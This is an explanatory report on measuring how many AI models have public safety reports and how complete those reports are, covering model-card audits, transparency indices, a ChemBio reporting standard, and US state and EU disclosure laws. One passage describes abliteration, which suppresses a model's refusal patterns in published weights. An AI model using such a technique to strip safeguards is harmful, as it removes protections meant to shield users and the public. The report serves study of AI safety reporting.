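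The two studies also looked at different models. SemiAnalysis tried to include every model from nine companies in one country over almost six years, while the Hugging Face study took the most downloaded models, whoever made them. The samples overlap somewhat, since the Hugging Face sample includes models from DeepSeek and 96 of its 500 models (19.2%) are Alibaba's Qwen models. But subtracting one study's percentage from the other's would not give the share of cards without results.

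Within the 500 there was no sign that more popular models had better documentation, and so no sign that a count weighted by use would look better than a plain one. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance keywords a model's documentation contained. The developer's identity mattered much more: Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many such keywords and Qwen's relatively few. This suggests that what goes into a card depends more on the company's habits than on demand from users. All 500 models were already popular, however, so the comparison doesn't show that obscure models are as well documented as famous ones.

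The rule for matching documents to models can change a count substantially. In the same study, Chae and colleagues also counted acceptable use policies, which set out what users may not do with a model, and found them for 106 of the 500 models (21.2%). They left out Alibaba's published policy for Qwen because the cards and licences for the Qwen models don't refer to it. Counting it for all 96 Qwen models would have raised the total to 202, or about 40%.

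Either choice is defensible. Anyone who searches for the policy can read it, but someone who downloads a Qwen model and reads everything that comes with it won't learn that the policy exists. The same question arises when a developer publishes safety results in a blog post or academic paper that the model's own page doesn't mention. A study that searches widely measures what a determined researcher could find, while one that reads only the model card measures what an ordinary user is likely to see.

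### Fourteen image and video generators

A smaller audit avoided the keyword problem by having people read the documents. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 widely used image and video generators chosen from public leaderboards. It checked whether each had a public model card or system card, and whether the card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content or child sexual abuse material. Nine generators had a card, and the other five (Runway's Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika and Luma) did not.

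| What counts as coverage | Generators that qualify | Share of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Any public card | Sora, Sora 2, DALL-E 3, Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image | 64% |
| An evaluation in at least one of the three areas | Sora, Sora 2, DALL-E 3 | 21% |
| Evaluations in all three areas | Sora, Sora 2 | 14% |

All three generators that remain under the second rule come from OpenAI. Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 both have cards, but the auditors found no evaluation in them for any of the three areas. The cards may still include safety results on other subjects, which the audit did not cover.

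With only 14 entries, a single new card would move the first figure by seven percentage points. The list also counts Sora and Sora 2 separately but includes Midjourney, Pika and Luma without version numbers. If the audit had given each Midjourney version its own row, and none had a card, the share with a card would have fallen even though no company had published less. The list shows that some very popular products have no public card, but it is much less useful for estimating an industry-wide rate.

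### Whether a variant can share its parent's report

SemiAnalysis did not extend a model's result to its other sizes and versions. This strict choice probably accounts for a good part of the low total, because developers often release the same model in many sizes and may test only the largest, assuming that the findings hold for the rest.

As a rough calculation, if each of the 31 results also counted for closely related models, in families of five releases, coverage would rise from 3.6% to 18% (155 of 857). With families of ten, it would reach 36%. Covering half of all releases would require families of about 14 on average. Some families may be that large, but it would be surprising if the average were. Even a generous rule could therefore leave most releases without a result. These figures assume that each result comes from a different family, and coverage would rise less if several came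 from the same one.

Variants can also make comparisons between companies misleading. Suppose one developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest, while another releases a single model and publishes its results. Each has published results for one model, but the first scores 12.5% and the second 100%. According to Arab 48, SemiAnalysis warned against treating the company percentages as a safety ranking because the companies differ in how they name versions and sizes.

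A model's safety results can go out of date when its developer trains it further. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) attributes its capability gains to post-training alone. GLM-5.3 improved significantly on GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks for exploiting software vulnerabilities, so a cyber test of GLM-5.2 would have understated what GLM-5.3 could do.

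Some models don't have an obvious parent. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek has distilled models that started as other base models, and Chae and colleagues note that these are subject to both the MIT licence and the original models' licence terms. Much of a distilled model's behaviour comes from the larger model rather than from its own base model, so a safety report on either one describes only part of what went into it. The study found that developers rarely disclose this kind of influence in any standard way. An outsider who wanted to be generous and count a parent model's report would often not know whose report to look for.

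Applying a original model's safety results to a modified version is most doubtful when someone has changed the model on purpose. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can alter them. A technique called abliteration suppresses the internal patterns associated with refusing requests. It takes fairly little computation and can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse without any retraining. The altered model may have almost the same name and nearly all the same weights as the original, but the original's refusal rate would be a misleading description of it.

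### A small count of leading models

Variants raise a different problem for the best-known American models. Safety reports on these models are common, but it is often unclear which model a report covers. The table below is an illustrative hand count of five prominent releases from 2025, two of which are variants.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Public on release day? | Own or parent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
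| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Model card | No, it came in April | Own |
| o3 | April 2025 | System card shared with o4-mini | Yes | Own |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | o3 system card | Yes | Parent's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | System card | Yes | Own |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | GPT-5 system card | Yes | Parent's |

Coverage of these five models, which are among the most closely watched in the world, ranges from 40% to 100% depending on the counting rule. Two qualify under a strict rule that requires a model's own report by release day. Three qualify if late reports count, and all five qualify if variants can also use their parent model's report.

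OpenAI described o3-pro as using the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 system card. Similarly, GPT-5 Pro runs GPT-5's reasoning model with more parallel computation while it works on an answer. The GPT-5 system card names this setting, but OpenAI treated its results for the ordinary reasoning model as a good proxy and didn't repeat the safety evaluations. The card could arguably count as GPT-5 Pro's own, since it names the variant and explains how the results apply. Under a stricter reading, a result counts only if it comes from testing the released version itself.

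Whether a parent model's results are a reasonable proxy for the pro version's depends on what was tested. A model that refuses to help with a weapon will probably still refuse when given more computation, because its training hasn't changed. Results from tests of dangerous capabilities are less likely to carry over. People pay for pro versions because extra computation gives better answers on difficult problems, and some dangerous tasks are difficult problems. The extra computation may not matter if the parent was far below a danger threshold, but if the parent was just below, its result is weak evidence that the pro version is also below. A count that listed inherited results in a separate column would therefore be more informative than a yes or no for each release.

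Five models from two companies are too few to estimate a rate, and the count stops in August 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026. The five were also chosen for their prominence, so their percentages can't be compared with the Chinese figure of 3.6%. Including every small, specialised or experimental model that Google and OpenAI released in 2025 would change the percentages, probably by a lot.

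### Which day counts as the launch

The table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as late because it uses the March release of the experimental version as the release date. The card was public by the time of Google's general release in June, and using that date would raise the strict share from 40% to 60%. There is a good argument for the earlier date, since the public could already use the model, but developers can apply the label "experimental" as they like.

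Staged releases make it harder to judge whether a safety report was published on time. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through its coding products. It planned to have selected security partners test the model next, then give software developers access, and finally release the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and red teaming. Its blog post indicated that the weights would come two weeks after launch. A safety report published with the weights would be on time for people who download the model, but two weeks late for those already using it through the coding products. SemiAnalysis dated releases from their first public appearance, so it would presumably have counted such a report as late.

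Inferential Gap considers this the first time a Chinese developer has explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns. Staging could perversely count against the company, because a developer that begins with limited access and finishes its testing before the riskiest step may be classed as late, while one that releases everything at once with a short report is classed as on time. Recording a date for each stage would avoid this problem but would produce several coverage figures for the same model.

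It is also unclear whether some of the published findings on GLM-5.3 count as safety results. At launch, Z.ai reported that the model led a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities and had identified nearly 2,500 real ones. A researcher could count these as a dangerous-capability result, because they are specific findings about a named model and concern an ability that an attacker could use. A researcher could also dismiss them as advertising, because a company would publish the same findings to sell a coding model. Z.ai's statement that it had given the model "deep safety alignment" is not a result on its own, because it is a general claim about training.

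### When researchers find nothing

A published result is good evidence that a test took place, but failing to find one is weaker evidence. The developer may not have tested the model, or may have kept the results private. The results may also be public in a document that the researchers missed or that uses a slightly different name for the model. SemiAnalysis therefore confined its conclusion to the materials it had examined.

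The last of these possibilities can be put in numbers. If the researchers found only a fraction d of the results that were really public, the true share is:

31 / (857 × d)

If the search found half of the published results (d = 0.5), the true share of releases with one is 7.2%. If it found a quarter, the share is 14.5%. For the true share to be half of all releases, the search must have missed about 13 of every 14 published results. A search of Chinese and English documents from nine companies over almost six years must have missed some, but it is very unlikely to have missed that many. The finding that most releases have no public model-specific result therefore looks fairly secure.

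The count is much weaker evidence of how many models were tested. If the published results are genuine, developers tested at least 31 of the 857 models (3.6%), and they may have tested all of them. Nothing in the study narrows that range, so it wouldn't support a headline claiming that Chinese companies don't test 96% of their models. The figure describes what people outside the companies can check, which matters because a customer or regulator can't rely on a test that they have no way of knowing about.

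Developers sometimes have a legitimate reason for having no result to publish. In the United States, it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material, even as a test, or to prompt a model for it directly. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test related concepts instead or avoid such testing. An empty cell in the audit for this risk may therefore partly reflect the law, since the kind of test result expected for jailbreaks may be unlawful to produce here. The law doesn't excuse a company from publishing a card, and OpenAI's Sora cards show that a developer can discuss the subject.

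Publishing detailed information about safeguards helps responsible users choose a well-protected model, but it also helps offenders find a poorly protected one, as Kale and colleagues point out. A developer might cite this risk when it withholds a result. The risk is a stronger reason to withhold the details of a weakness than the fact that a test took place. It can hardly explain 813 releases with no disclosure of any kind, many of which are presumably small models with little sensitive information to withhold.

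Researchers could make these counts more useful by recording general claims of testing separately from silence. The counts currently treat DeepSeek's statement about its evaluations the same as no statement at all. Researchers could also record whether each release was among its developer's most capable models at the time. Counting only those models would reduce the denominator from 857 to perhaps a few dozen and produce a figure that bears more directly on frontier AI.

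## How much of a model's risk a published report describes

Counting safety reports treats a model with one published refusal rate the same as a model with a hundred pages of test results. Several groups of researchers have instead scored what the reports contain. None of them can measure the share of a model's risk that a report describes, because that would require a complete list of the model's risks. They list what a good report would include and check how many of those items appear, so the score depends heavily on the list.

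The lists differ in purpose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how open a company is about the whole business of building and selling a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) assesses a model's public documents and gives extra weight to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly companies behave. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose the narrowest list, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

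| Study | Sample | Score for each item | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, with one flagship model each | Yes or no on 100 questions | Number of yeses |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 50 models | Detailed, mentioned or absent | Weighted percentage |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Letter grade in each of six domains | Average of the domain grades |
| McCaslin and colleagues | One test in one report at a time | 1, 0.5 or 0 on up to 28 criteria | Criteria met, out of those that apply |

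### What companies disclose about risk

The Transparency Index has 100 questions, of which 34 concern what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

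Only ten of the questions are in the groups on risks and on mitigations built into the model, so the total score is a poor guide to either. Writer, which sells models to businesses, scored 72 overall but got only two of five points each for risks and mitigations. OpenAI scored 35 overall but got three points for risks and four for mitigations, so a reader would have learned more about a model's dangers from OpenAI than from Writer.

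The individual questions are more useful than the total. They show how quickly coverage of the same 13 flagship models falls as the requirement gets stricter:

| What the developer must disclose | Models that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 | 92% |
| The risks it considered | 9 | 69% |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 | 31% |
| Evidence of how well its mitigations work | 3 | 23% |
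| Risk tests that outsiders can rerun | 1 | 8% |

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the gap between the first and third rows. Good capability results help sell a model, whereas published risks could lead to lawsuits. The four companies in the third row are AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google isn't among them, although its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro contains chemical and biological test results. Companies get the point only if they publish results at release, and Google's report came later, which may be why it got no point. A "no" in this row is therefore weak evidence that a company ran no tests.

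IBM is the only company in the last row, but its models are almost certainly far from the frontier. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small fraction of what OpenAI probably spent on the final training run alone for GPT-4.5. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. An average that counts every company equally may therefore overstate how much the public knows about the largest models.

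### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but much of the method changed between editions. For 2025, the researchers introduced 55 new questions, derived 36 from old ones and kept nine unchanged. They also made some questions harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of several capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically trained for. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), said that later versions would adjust the questions as the field changed. These adjustments keep the index relevant but make it a poor measure of trends.

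The number of companies writing their own reports for the index also changed, falling from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. The 2024 reports often included information the companies had never published before. For the other six companies assessed in 2025, the researchers had to search for public information. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the effort those companies put in. All the companies could also respond to their initial scores, and the average rose by almost ten points after they did. The index therefore partly measures a company's willingness to cooperate with the researchers, although that cooperation also makes more information public.

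Some of the decline reflects companies becoming less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. New companies with low scores can't explain those losses, but harder questions could explain part of them. The evidence doesn't show that the industry as a whole became less open by 17 points.

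### Topics mentioned and topics described

In the first of two exercises in the Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and recorded whether each of 11 topics was described in detail, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, 60% on bias and fairness, and 20% on interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs).

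A caption in the paper describes safety-critical categories as often below 50%, but of the figures just given, only interpretability is that low. The more serious problem is that cards frequently mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail. This agrees with the larger count of popular Hugging Face models in the previous section, where many "safety" entries were disclaimers. Both samples consist largely of ordinary open models, so neither gives a rate for frontier developers.

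The 100 cards also used 947 different section names, and information about usage appeared under 97 of them. A program that searches for the heading "Safety evaluation" would miss many cards that describe a safety evaluation under another name.

For the second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues built an automated system that searches the web for documents about a model and has three language models judge each topic by majority vote. It scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. The largest losses were for tests of deceptive behaviour, where the models lost 148 of 200 possible points (74%). They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% of those for child safety.

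Automated scores of this kind need expert checking. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help gather information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, the agent found more than the human researchers on 13 of the 100 questions per company, and less on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and it often took an expert to notice. A scoring system without expert review could give a company credit for a test it never described, while a purely human search would probably miss some disclosures.

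xAI shows how far apart the studies can be. It scored 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index and about 80% in the Atlas. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it D- for risk assessment, citing weak testing and a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. Part of the difference comes from the models. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1, which say a good deal about refusals and misuse. The rest probably comes from the lists themselves and from who did the scoring.

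### Choosing the weights

A report's total score depends on how the items are weighted, and there is no agreed way to set the weights. In the Atlas, safety evaluation makes up 25% of the score, critical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons 20%, and risk mitigations 4%. A report with perfect technical information and nothing in those three sections would score 51%. In the Transparency Index, a company could miss every point in the groups on risks and model mitigations and still score 90.

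Some of the smaller weights are hard to defend. The Atlas gives one point for red-teaming results, the same as for naming the organisation that built the model. Information about the training dataset is worth seven points, while chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together are worth five. Mamirov and colleagues argue that unequal weights are better than equal ones, which hide the gaps that matter most for oversight. That seems right, but it doesn't justify these particular weights.

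The Future of Life Institute leaves much of the grading to its reviewers' judgment. Seven experts receive evidence on 37 indicators, and each grades companies in the domains they know best, weighting the indicators within each domain as they see fit. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. It acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgment and keeping the grades consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement among reviewers or an average of very different grades.

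The final step also uses a fixed weighting, with risk assessment and governance each counting for one-sixth of the overall grade. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. If its risk assessment grade had been an F instead of a C+, its overall score would have dropped by about 0.4, leaving it roughly level with second-place OpenAI. The domain grade is therefore a better guide to safety reporting than the overall ranking.

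### Disclosure and safety

A more basic objection is that these scores reward openness whether or not the model is safe. A developer gets the same point for publishing an alarming result as for publishing a reassuring one, and gets nothing for careful tests it keeps private. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and they warn against using their standard to judge whether a model is safe. A report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. That is fair for a reporting standard, since outsiders can't challenge a test they know nothing about.

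The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies' conduct. For risk assessment, its reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all received an F. The reviewers relied mostly on public evidence, supplemented by a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute says that it is difficult to separate poor transparency from poor practice and that it can't independently verify companies' claims. The reviewers found little to assess for the four companies with an F, so those grades largely reflect how little the companies disclosed. These companies may have tested their models more than outsiders can tell.

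The grades for the leading companies are more informative because there is more to examine. The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model chosen for the index. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Hardly any company had a fully independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test. Even a report that described every test a company ran could omit a serious risk that nobody tested for.

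A report written at release also cannot include what happens afterwards. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations to see what they disclose about models already in use. It judged that the leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing usage information, but only moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field had made limited progress on reporting incidents and violations. The public now knows more about how people use AI at work, but not how common harms or serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. A developer may predict in a system card that safeguards will stop most misuse, but outsiders have little data to check this.

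### Whether a reader could judge a result

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. To interpret that score, a reader would need to know how well experts do, how hard the questions are, how much the score varies between runs and whether the testers got the best performance out of the model. The STREAM standard lists such details for chemical and biological benchmarks.

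Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat that the test relates to, how the questions were written and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with humans, and the conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test. A report earns half a point for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for more detail. For the comparison between graders, the minimum is to say whether they largely agreed, and full credit requires a statistic. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer that uses a published test gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the original paper.

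Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. All three included a version of the same virology test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the research group SecureBio, but none gave all the details that the standard asks for:

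| Detail | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals for that test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question | No | No | No |
| Full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities | No | No | No |
| Concrete results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results look different when human scores are included. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not whether the new level was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

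The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI's earlier model, o1, and o3 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI disclosed that each question had a single correct choice. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference between the two models. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that its format differed from a recommendation SecureBio hadn't yet published, but readers who relied on the first result would have missed a nine-point improvement in a dangerous area. For another test, ProtocolQA, OpenAI clearly explained that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

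Anthropic's report on Opus 4 describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gives no sample question. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of an attack, and these two abilities would imply very different levels of danger.

Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, and the other seven were not met in any. A report that combined the best practices of all three would therefore be a good deal better than any of them. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could apply the criteria differently, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They also thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time, so the reports of 2026 may do better. The standard covers only one area of risk and one kind of test, so a report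 could do well on it while neglecting cyberattacks.

### Details withheld for security

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A sample question about a pathogen might help an attacker, and a full account of how testers drew out a model's abilities might help someone misuse the model or a competitor copy it. Publishing a whole test also lets its questions leak into later models' training data.

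McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard around these concerns. Developers may black out the dangerous parts of a question, and one sample question reveals much less than the whole test. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and receive credit if that body confirms in the report what it saw. This depends on the body being independent, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that some outside testers take payment from the developers whose models they test.

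Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough about how they protect model weights from theft to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues similarly conclude that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

Security is a strong reason to withhold the name of a pathogen, but a weak reason to omit a confidence interval or the number of questions in a test. It is no reason to omit an expert score that is already in a published paper, because repeating the score doesn't make it more dangerous.

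### Page counts

A report's length doesn't show how much information about risk it contains, although length is easy to measure and often used as a sign of thoroughness. Unconfirmed figures that circulated in July 2026 put the Claude Fable 5 system card at 319 pages and GPT-5.6's at 77. Even if both figures are accurate, the first card may not contain four times as much of this information.

Two of the 2025 reports make a better comparison because researchers have scored their contents. Anthropic's Claude 4 card is several times as long as OpenAI's o3 card but scored no better. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for another test. Anthropic's card met no more than 11 of 23 for any chemical or biological test.

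Long cards often cover more subjects. Mamirov and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documentation includes interpretability studies and an assessment of the model's own welfare, which add pages but don't help a reader judge a biology result. Some cards also cover more than one model, as both of these 2025 cards do. The most useful additions can be very short. A human baseline is a single number, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences could meet many of their criteria. But a card can also be too short, since two pages can't describe twenty tests properly.

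### From a yes or no to a fraction

Content scores can be used directly in the coverage formula. Instead of being either 1 or 0, r(i) can then take any value in between. The three reports that Reed and colleagues examined all contain chemical and biological results, so a simple count gives coverage of 100%. If r(i) is instead the share of applicable criteria that a report at least partly meets, using ProtocolQA for o3 and the highest-scoring test for each of the others, the result is:

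(11/20 + 11/23 + 5/19) ÷ 3 ≈ 43%

Giving half credit for partly met criteria would lower the figure further. The 43% describes how well three developers reported one kind of test, so it does not show that 57% of the risk went unreported. A missing grader statistic also lowers the score as much as a missing human baseline, though the baseline matters far more to most readers.

A single fraction also doesn't show which details are missing. If two reports score 50%, one might describe its tests fully but never explain its conclusions, while the other might state firm conclusions but give almost no details of its tests. A regulator deciding whether to trust a developer's safety claim would need different information from each developer, so the scores on individual criteria are worth publishing alongside any total.

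## Which models and developers the law requires to report

Most of the reports that researchers scored in 2025 were voluntary, so a developer could leave out a result or a whole model without breaking any law. Some developers are now legally required to report. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

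These laws set a minimum for coverage, but they leave out many models, and much of what they require goes only to officials.

| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue line | None for a basic report, more than $500 million a year for safety results | None |
| Event that triggers a report | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Placing a model on the EU market, with a notice to the Commission due earlier |
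| Main contents | Basic facts about the model and, from large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Risk assessment, test results and safeguards |
| Who can read the main report | Anyone, apart from redactions | The EU's AI Office |
| Other documents for officials | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Notice of training compute, incident reports |

### Public reports in the three states

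California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat almost word for word California's list of what a transparency report must contain, so only large developers have to report safety findings in any of the three states.

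The $500 million revenue threshold counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. A start-up whose sales jumped from $100 million to $2 billion in one year wouldn't have to provide safety summaries until the following year. A small lab controlled by a large company would have to provide them from the start.

All three laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer could therefore comply without publishing anything about bias, child safety or bad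 medical advice.

The laws don't specify which tests a developer must run for the risks they cover. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage these risks. One large developer could summarize thirty tests and another two, and both reports might be lawful. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make reports easier to compare, since developers use many different headings for the same information.

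All three laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework, but a framework doesn't count as a report on any model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on frontier AI rules built around such frameworks.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers for months without publishing a report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 before these laws existed. A preview for a few paying customers would normally count as deployment. Illinois also exempts access for research, so giving a university group early access to a model might be exempt there but not in California.

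In New York and Illinois, only large developers face civil penalties for failing to publish a report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer above the compute threshold would still break the law if it published nothing, but neither statute sets a fine for that.

New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to list the company's models. The published lists would be useful, but outsiders would still need a list of models to calculate coverage.

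### Reports that only officials see

Large developers in the three states must also send officials summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the responsible office must agree to the change.

A developer could cover all its internal use in one of these summaries, and officials might not be able to tell from it how many models the developer has. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send. Skipping assessments would be risky, though, because the developer's public framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

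The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois. All three states restrict which officials can read them and exempt them from public-records requests. New York's exemption cites the wrong section of its own law for these summaries, probably because the California text it follows puts the reporting duty in a different place. A court would likely apply the exemption anyway.

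Reports of serious incidents are confidential too. Developers have 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public will see only yearly summaries with the details anonymized and combined, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Audits required in Illinois could make some of this public. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the reporting rules, including the rule on internal-use summaries. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. An audit could therefore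 reveal that a developer had failed to report on a model, even if the audit report contained little information about the model itself.

The Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties, including the audit, don't begin until 2028. The duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, while the duty to publish transparency reports has no separate start date. A large developer may therefore have to summarize assessments made under its framework a year before Illinois requires it to have one. This should make little practical difference, since the same developers already need a framework in California.

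Anyone reporting a coverage figure should specify who can read the reports included in it. An internal-use summary that covers a particular model gives an official some information about it, so r(i) in the coverage formula could be 1 for the official but is 0 for everyone else.

### What the EU requires

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the three states' threshold, and the reports it requires go mainly to the regulator. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

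Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's training compute before it starts the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the calculation. Outsiders can often only guess at this figure, but the Commission can have it months before release, with an expected error of no more than 30%.

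A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the safety duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model in the EU. The report is close to a full system card written for a regulator. It describes the model, the risks the developer considered, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead. Signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a developer can follow the Code without publishing a new safety report. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that it has met them.

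The EU AI Act requires developers to publish one document for each model, a summary of the content used to train it. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and contains no safety findings. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. If the list were complete, researchers could measure coverage by checking whether each model on it has a public report.

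The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

### How later training counts

In all three states, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If the original run took 8 × 10^25 operations and the developer added 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put the model over the threshold.

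The result could be different if one company published the original model and another added the reinforcement learning. The model would still have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. On a literal reading, neither company would qualify, so neither would have to report. Companies that only use others' models or build applications on top of them are also outside New York's definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

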